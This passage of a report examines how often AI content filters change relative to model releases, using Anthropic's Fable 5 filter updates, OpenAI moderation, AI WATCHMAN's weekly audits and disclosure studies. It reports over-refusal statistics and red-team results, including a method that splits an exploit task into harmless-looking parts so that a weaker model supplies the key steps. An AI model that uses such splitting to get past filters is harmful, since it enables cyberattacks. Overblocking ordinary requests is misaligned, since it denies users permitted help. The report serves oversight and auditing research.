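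- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, where any block is probably a mistake.

Anthropic also proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity.

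Judging by Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably have scored 0, because weaker models could do the same things. It still led to a retrained filter, presumably because the government had restricted the model over it. The timing of a filter update can therefore depend on who is alarmed by a weakness as well as on how dangerous it is.

### Retraining the biology filter

The next retraining went the other way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes several weeks of work:

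1. Staff rewrote the filter's constitution, or written rules, and described permitted uses in much more detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. The team produced new training data from the revised rules.
4. It retrained the filter on that data.
5. It checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research while letting more harmless questions through.

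In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, discuss symptoms or explain textbook biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. To show why such subjects are hard to sort, Anthropic cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

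The update didn't change the cyber filter, so total fallbacks must have fallen by less than 85 percent. A programmer who never asked about biology would have noticed no difference. If biology had caused 40 of every 100 fallbacks, for instance, an 85 percent cut in those would have reduced the total by 34 percent.

By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8, used at launch, as the weaker model that answers blocked biology requests. Anthropic mentioned this without presenting it as a change, but it counts as one under the counting rule because blocked users get answers from a different model. It was probably a small loosening, since Anthropic calls Opus 5 capable but says it is less capable than Fable 5 in biology.

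### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and used the August biology filter. Launch coverage, including Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), repeated the 85 percent figure, so anyone counting announcements could easily count the August update twice. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general, but its *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

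The new part was the cyber filter, which Anthropic says produces 60 percent fewer false positives than before. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. It still may not develop exploits or search compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to search because they often lack the source code.

A rule change can greatly reduce the number of blocked requests without making the filter any better at telling requests apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old filter blocked 100 requests, of which 40 asked for vulnerabilities in source code and 60 were ordinary programming. If the new rule allows the first group, the filter needs to let through only 20 of the other 60 to reach the advertised 60 percent drop. Anthropic didn't publish the actual split.

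In one version of the figure, Anthropic reported about 60 percent fewer interventions per session in its Claude Code programming tool than under "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that means the July filter, some of the improvement only undid July's tightening. For example, if July had raised interventions from 100 to 125, a 60 percent cut would bring them to 50, which is 50 percent below the launch level.

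Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the new filter produces fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, so the filtering has loosened overall since June. It adds that the filter still triggers more often than the one on Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is more capable in cybersecurity and Anthropic wanted a wider margin.

Commercial pressure may have played a part. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

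The most recent announced change came with Fable 5.2, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing found about 55 percent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60 percent and biology blocks down about 40 percent. If those were the only two kinds, about three-quarters of the blocks before the change were cyber blocks.

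Two successive cuts of 60 percent would leave 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the earlier cyber interventions, a fall of 84 percent. This estimate is rough because the first figure covers sessions in Claude Code, while the second combines several products. Users may also ask a new model for different things.

### Did more harmful requests get through?

Fewer blocks would not be worthwhile if the filter also missed more of what it should catch. There is little public evidence on whether the biology filter did. Anthropic said that the new version still "generally" caught what it should, but gave no miss rate for either the old or the new version.

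More evidence is available for the cyber filter in Fable 5.1. It got the highest possible score on Anthropic's set of harmful cyber examples, but a test with a perfect score can't show whether one version is slightly worse than another. A more useful comparison ran an automated attacker against both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacker could send up to 400 requests per task, see when it was blocked, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5.

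Anthropic also paid outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities, and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, it produced one by dividing the task into harmless-looking parts and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Glukhov and colleagues described this piece-by-piece approach. The safeguards on Fable 5.2 also monitor usage across multiple requests, which could help against this approach.

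Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Even if we treat the harmful questions as a random sample, that leaves room for a real failure rate of a few percent. If the attacker could succeed on 3 percent of such questions, it would still fail on all 100 about one time in twenty:

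$$(1-0.03)^{100}\approx 0.05.$$

A rise in misses from 0.5 to 1 percent would therefore be practically invisible in a test of this size.

The generator's own refusals changed at the same time. Without filters or a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.7 percent of harmful requests, compared with 96.9 percent for Fable 5. On Claude.ai, where a system prompt applies, both models scored about 99.5 percent. The requests covered 16 policy areas, and drug questions explained most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5, so these scores don't measure cyber refusals specifically. But if users receive different answers after a new model arrives, outsiders can't attribute the change to the filter alone.

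Anthropic also looks for harmful conversations that its filters missed. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation just after answering and flags suspicious ones for review. The system blocks nothing, so changes to it aren't filter updates under the counting rule. On Fable 5, it flagged 78 percent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two automated systems, so they don't count conversations that both missed.

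Whether misses rose also depends on which rules define a miss. In June, prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities counted as a bypass. Since September, Fable 5.1 has been allowed to identify them in source code for anyone who asks. The newer system probably lets more through by the July rules, which aimed to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other models couldn't find, but the September rules permit those answers, so they no longer count as misses.

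The evidence is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it reduced false positives without making the cyber filter noticeably easier to break. However, the evidence doesn't rule out a small increase in misses, and nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or testers it hired.

### Filter updates against model releases

Under the counting rule, there were four filter updates and one new generator in the 84 days from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. If only retraining counts, there were two filter updates, or one every six weeks. The cyber update of 1 September should be listed separately because it arrived with the new model. The suspension doesn't count because it switched off the generator without changing a filter.

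The ratio shrinks if the comparison covers more of Anthropic's products. The company also released Opus 5 during those 84 days, so the count would be two retrained Fable filters to at least two new generators. A fair count would also have to include changes to Opus 5's filters.

Fable 5's first months were also unusual, because Anthropic had launched it with filters it knew were too broad and had promised to narrow them, and the government's intervention sped up one of the retrainings. Both later loosenings came with a new model. If that continues, the Fable filters and their generator will change at about the same rate.

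## How often do other filters change, and can outsiders tell?

Anthropic announced its changes to Fable 5's filters with dates, which made them easy to count. There is often less public information about changes to other filters. Outsiders can count the versions a company names, or send the same material to a filter repeatedly and see whether the results change. The two methods can give different results, because a company can change a filter without renaming it.

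### OpenAI's moderation models

OpenAI launched its moderation service for developers in 2022. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a new model built on GPT-4o on 26 September 2024. It replaced text-moderation-007, so OpenAI had probably gone through several versions in about two years. The new model could check images for some kinds of harm, and it added two categories for text that gives advice on breaking the law. OpenAI reported a 42 percent improvement over the old model on its own test in 40 languages.

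The table sets OpenAI's moderation models for developers beside some of the generators it released.

| Date | Moderation models | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Service launched | |
| 26 September 2024 | omni-moderation replaces text-moderation-007 | |
| 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5 |
| 9 July 2026 | | GPT-5.6 Sol, in ChatGPT |
| By 29 September 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra |
| 29 September 2026 | | GPT-6.1 Sol |
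| 26 October 2026 | | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 16 November 2026 | Separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse | |
| By 24 November 2026 | omni-moderation still current | GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the date GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in ChatGPT, and its *Release notes* give a date for GPT-6.1 Terra. In November 2026, OpenAI offered approved organisations an image classifier to help them decide which pictures a person should review first. This new filter covers only one subject, so it doesn't replace the general filter.

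Between September 2024 and late November 2026, OpenAI released at least eight named generators and announced no named successor to its general moderation model. If the image classifier counts as an update, the ratio of moderation updates to generator releases is below one to eight, because the list of generators is incomplete.

New names for existing models can also inflate a count of generators. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* for 7 August 2026 lists a model called daybreak-blue-latest, which gives approved security workers access to existing general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

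OpenAI may have changed the moderation model without announcing it. Developers usually request the model as omni-moderation-latest, an alias that the company can point at a different model at any time. OpenAI says in its guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and warns customers that they may have to readjust any rules based on the model's scores. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* also gives a dated name, Omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which identifies a snapshot, but customers can't tell from it which model the alias points to today.

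The ratio also covers only the moderation models that OpenAI offers to developers. OpenAI may update the filters inside its own products, such as the safety reasoning model in ChatGPT Images 2.5, on a different schedule.

### Filters that run elsewhere

Filters that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Stable Diffusion filter, are easier to identify. A downloaded copy stays the same until someone replaces it, and new versions often have new names, such as Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3.

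An outsider with two copies of a filter can compare their hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If the files differ at all, the hashes will almost certainly differ too. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies each model it runs by a hash and keeps the old versions available. A company that wanted to prove which filter it was running could do the same.

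Outsiders can't tell from Meta's version numbers when a chatbot company installs a new version of Llama Guard or changes the filter's threshold without changing the model file.

Cloud companies complicate the count further because one generator can have two sets of filters, which two companies update on their own schedules. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service turns on content filtering by default, while OpenAI's own service for developers doesn't apply that filtering.

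### Testing the same pages every week

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe AI WATCHMAN, which repeats one test on a schedule and publishes the results. It works like this:

1. The team chose 421 subjects. Most came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 were subjects that researchers had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web.
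2. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these subjects and fixed the version of each page, so that later edits couldn't affect the results.
3. Every week, the system sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation service and records which ones it flags.
4. Every two weeks, it asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and records refusals. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gets the pages in both English and Chinese.

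Wikipedia pages are mostly harmless, so the test is better at detecting overblocking than missed harm. The table compares the first and last complete rounds in the published figures for summer 2025. A complete round had 3,774 checks, apparently because some pages belong to more than one subject.

| System | First complete round | Last complete round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 90 flagged (27 June) | 90 flagged (1 September) |
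| GPT-4.1 | 183 refused (26 August) | 194 refused (1 September) |
| GPT-5 | 29 refused (15 August) | 44 refused (2 September) |
| DeepSeek, English | 98 refused (30 June) | 96 refused (14 August) |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 104 refused (14 July) | 103 refused (10 August) |

The moderation service hardly changed over 66 days. It flagged 90 items in seven of the nine complete rounds and 89 in the other two. This is better evidence of stability than a lack of announcements, because an update that changed even one verdict in a thousand would have altered about four results.

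The older text-only moderation model seems to have stayed the same for even longer. OpenAI still offered it in summer 2025 under the alias text-moderation-latest. Dai and colleagues ran it on inputs from an earlier audit and got outputs that matched the recorded ones, so they dated it to July 2024. OpenAI could have replaced the model behind that alias without telling anyone, but apparently hadn't done so for about a year.

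OpenAI's newer moderation model flagged 90 of the 3,774 items, 7.5 times as many as the 12 flagged by the older model. Violence accounted for 81.5 percent of the newer model's flags. One flagged page described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The newer model may well catch more harmful material too, but this test can't show that. This one announced update made the filter much stricter, at least on encyclopedia pages, so a filter can change a lot even if it is rarely updated.

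The steady total is limited evidence that the filter didn't change. Encyclopedia pages contain no jailbreaks, so OpenAI could have retrained the filter against a new jailbreak without affecting any of them. The total also stays the same when one page is newly flagged and another newly passes. Dai and colleagues count 92 pages on which the moderation service was inconsistent, more than it flagged in any one round. That figure may include differences between the older and newer models. If it doesn't, many individual verdicts changed while the total stayed steady.

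Comparing scores would reveal more changes than comparing flags. If a page's violence score went from 0.30 to 0.35, its flag might stay the same, but an observer would know that something had changed. The moderation service returns these scores and is free, which makes it unusually easy to monitor.

### Changes in the generators' refusals

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed more than the filter did over the same summer. GPT-5's refusals rose from 29 to 44 in under three weeks, although it still refused far less than GPT-4.1. Dai and colleagues combined the moderation service's flags with the refusals of the best available GPT model to estimate what a ChatGPT user would experience. This combined rate fell sharply when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1 in August. The drop came from the generator, since the moderation service had hardly changed.

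Some of the drop may reflect a different style of refusing. Dai and colleagues identified refusals by searching for known phrases, and they needed an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. They didn't count answers that avoided the request without openly declining it, such as a summary in place of the full text, and GPT-5 often responded this way. GPT-5 therefore openly refuses less often, but the share of requests it fulfills rose by less than its measured refusal rate fell.

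GPT-4.1's rate is hard to interpret for a different reason. Nearly 70 percent of its refusals cited the length of the page, compared with 5 percent of GPT-5's. Those refusals may reflect an avoidance of long outputs rather than a content policy. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 repeated more than 380 items that were longer than one it had refused as too long.

Dai and colleagues noticed two sudden changes on political subjects. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent of the pages, while GPT-5 and the moderation service showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's soon reached 30 percent. OpenAI had not announced any change of policy on abortion. They note that Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but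 treat any connection as speculation.

These percentages cover very few pages. GPT-5's 20 percent on abortion was two pages, which implies that the subject had ten. Suppose a model refused each of ten pages at random 20 percent of the time. The chance that a single round would contain no refusals is

$$(1-0.2)^{10}\approx 0.11.$$

A jump from zero to two could therefore happen without any change to the model.

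To check, Dai and colleagues sent some of the requests to GPT-4.1 again, 100 times each. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed in the regular rounds, so a single attempt can miss even a frequent refusal.

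Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. Their repeats show that GPT-4.1 often refused these pages in September, but nobody had run 100 repeats before the increase, so its size remains uncertain. More repeats would be expensive. One round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, and the team estimated that weekly rounds for all the chatbots would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Repeating every request could multiply that by a hundred.

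Even a well-measured change in a chatbot's refusals may not come from the chatbot's own training. GPT-5 sometimes returned an error message saying that OpenAI had limited access to the content for safety reasons. DeepSeek often did something similar, and its Chinese-language refusals came as error codes. An error code suggests that a separate filter stopped the request, but Dai and colleagues count it as a refusal by the model. Anyone trying to distinguish filter updates from changes in refusal training would have to count these errors separately, and even then could only infer which component produced them.

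### Classifiers that changed under the same name

Commercial classifiers were changing while keeping the same names well before chatbots became popular. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) tested services sold by companies including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, sending each service the same data two or three times between 2020 and 2022. The services recognised speech, emotions, objects and text, and none was a safety filter. Performance changed in more than 60 percent of the 63 combinations of a service and a test dataset.

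Some of these updates helped on one collection and hurt on another. Google's image service, for example, lost 1 percent on a collection called PASCAL and gained 3.7 percent on one called MIR. Services also changed at different rates, with those that recognised spoken commands changing a great deal and those that recognised facial emotions hardly at all.

A nearly constant accuracy could hide many changed verdicts. On 25,000 film reviews, Amazon's service changed about 10 percent of its verdicts between tests, while its accuracy moved by only about 1 percentage point. Each review had one of two labels, positive or negative, so every changed verdict either corrected an error or introduced one. If $c$ is the share of verdicts that changed and $g$ is the gain in accuracy, then

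$$\text{errors fixed}=\frac{c+g}{2},\qquad \text{errors added}=\frac{c-g}{2}.$$

With $c$ at 10 percent and $g$ at 1 percent, the update would correct about 1,375 errors and introduce about 1,125 new ones across the reviews. The same arithmetic applies to a content filter because it also has two verdicts. An update that slightly improves a filter's overall accuracy could let through many items that the previous version blocked.

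The confidence scores from Microsoft's speech service also rose by 31.7 percent on one collection between 2020 and 2021, while its accuracy fell by 1.5 percent. A customer who sent low-confidence results to a human reviewer would have sent fewer of them after the update, even though the service was making more mistakes.

Chen and colleagues' tests were many months apart, so they can show that a service changed but not how many times it was updated. A difference between 2020 and 2021 could come from one large update or fifty small ones.

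Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is, is closer to a content filter. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) studied how its changes affected research that relied on it. In 2020, researchers had used it to score about 100,000 sentences for a collection called RealToxicityPrompts. They split each sentence into an opening, or prompt, and a continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023.

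The number of prompts that scored above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 percent (the paper's text gives 49 percent). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. The change was larger at the top of the scale. The original collection had 25,000 full sentences with scores of 0.75 or more, and only 5,228 still scored that high in 2023. A website that blocked everything scoring 0.75 or more would have become far more lenient without changing its settings. Whether that was an improvement depends on how many of the newly permitted sentences were harmless.

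The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective API to measure how often each model produced toxic text, and it kept the old scores when it added new models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in April 2023, the results changed for 13 of the 37 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic. The benchmark was about six months old, so Perspective API must have changed within that time.

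Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the largest differences. Perspective API had an announcement list, but its operators said they couldn't notify users of every update. The proposed fix for benchmarks is a control set, a fixed group of texts that researchers score again whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the old results need rescoring. AI WATCHMAN's fixed pages serve the same purpose for content filters.

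### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that affects what users see, such as a change to the generator, a new safety classifier or a new rule for routing requests. The paper scores nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about public disclosure. The companies averaged 44 percent of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

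| What the company discloses | Companies, of nine |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| A page of release notes | 8 |
| Safety test results with numbers | 7 |
| Safety-relevant changes in the release notes | 2 |
| The exact model version that a safety evaluation tested | 1 |
| Which content policy applies to which model version | 0 |
| A way to match the running system to its evaluation | 0 |

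Release notes cover launches and prices much better than changes to existing models. Generator releases are therefore easy to count, but filter updates are easy to miss because they usually change the behaviour of a system that is already running. Only two companies flag safety-relevant changes, so the lack of an entry in another company's notes is almost no evidence that its filters stayed the same.

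The facts in the last two rows of the table limit what anyone can learn from published safety tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 refers to models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but developers request snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the report that links the two sets of names. Even if the names matched exactly, outsiders couldn't be sure which filter was running, because no company in the study let them check that the running classifiers were the ones it had tested. Content policies apply to a company's whole service, so a new policy can take effect without a new model version.

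A zero means Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence of disclosure. It doesn't show that a company made secret changes. Much of their evidence dates from around May 2026, before Anthropic announced its changes to Fable 5's filters.

### Why announced counts can mislead

Suppose one company makes six filter updates in a year and announces them all, while a second makes twenty and announces none. Someone counting announcements would wrongly conclude that the first company updates its filter more often, because the count reflects how open each company is about its updates.

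Anthropic updated its filter four times in the 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while OpenAI announced no replacement for its moderation model in 26 months. The companies may update on different schedules, disclose updates differently, or both. The two filters also do different jobs. AI WATCHMAN reduces the uncertainty for one of them, but only for ten weeks and one kind of text.

Generator counts have the same gap. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat while the model behind it changed across ten releases in nineteen months, though DeepSeek at least documented those changes. Counting by name would give one generator instead of the ten listed in the release notes.

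In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) found that a model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. In the study, language models decided whether to invest in imaginary startups whose founders differed only in details such as name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name through the same route a year later. That model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

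Facchini lists changes to safety filters, infrastructure and default settings among the things that can alter a model's answers while its name stays the same. Readers can't tell from the experiment which of these, if any, caused the change in answers, so they can't classify it as a filter update or a generator update.

If $F$ and $G$ are the announced numbers of filter updates and generator updates, and $f$ and $g$ are the silent ones, the true ratio is

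$$\frac{F+f}{G+g}.$$

Counting announcements leaves out silent changes. With two announced filter updates and four announced generator releases, the ratio of filter to generator updates appears to be one to two, but ten silent filter updates and no silent generator changes would make it three to one. A claim about which is updated more often needs some evidence about silent changes to both, from either a complete log or repeated testing.

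### Logging every change

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would require companies to disclose changes after launch. There are three kinds of trigger:

- **Capability triggers** apply when a change moves test results past a set limit, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives the system a dangerous new ability. The company would have to evaluate the system again in full.
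- **Drift triggers** apply when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The company would have to update its documentation.
- **Component triggers** apply whenever the company changes a part of the system around the model, such as a classifier, a system prompt or the routing of requests. The company would have to log the change within a fixed time.

The component trigger would help most in determining how often filters change. It applies regardless of the size of the effect, so a retrained filter would appear in the log even if few users noticed. If each entry gave the date, kind and direction of the change, researchers could count changes the same way for every company. The log would still have limited value if entries didn't show the size of each change, because replacing a whole filter and correcting one banned word would each count once.

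Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical limits only as examples, and they expect companies to object to the cost and the loss of flexibility. Secrecy may also help security, because a public entry about a retrained filter could prompt attackers to retry techniques that the old version blocked. A company could reduce that risk by publishing the date of the change immediately and the details later.

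Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that fixed tests create a different risk, because a company that knows which prompts will trigger disclosure can keep its answers to them steady while its other answers change. For example, if the test has 1,000 known prompts and the limit is a 5 percent change in refusals, a company could adjust its filter so that only 40 of those answers changed, even if the filter now treated a fifth of similar requests differently. Rotating the prompts, or letting trusted outsiders keep some of them secret, would make this harder but wouldn't rule it out.

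The scores behind the proposal also call for some caution, because one person assigned all of them. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so it is unknown how often two people would agree. The paper also contains a small inconsistency, giving the number of companies that document behaviour changes in existing models as four in the text but three in the score beside it. The zeros are probably more reliable, because the team searched specifically for counterexamples.

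The rules would work best for services that a company runs itself. Anyone who downloads an open model can change it or put a different filter in front of it, and Abraham and Bucknall leave that case to future work.

Outsiders would still need to check that a log was complete, and their legal position is uncertain. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that either forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover it. This is a strict count, because a ban on building rival products doesn't necessarily stop a university from testing a filter. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who test these systems in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. With that protection, a tester could send a private control set to the filter every week and ask the company about any change in the scores with no matching log entry.
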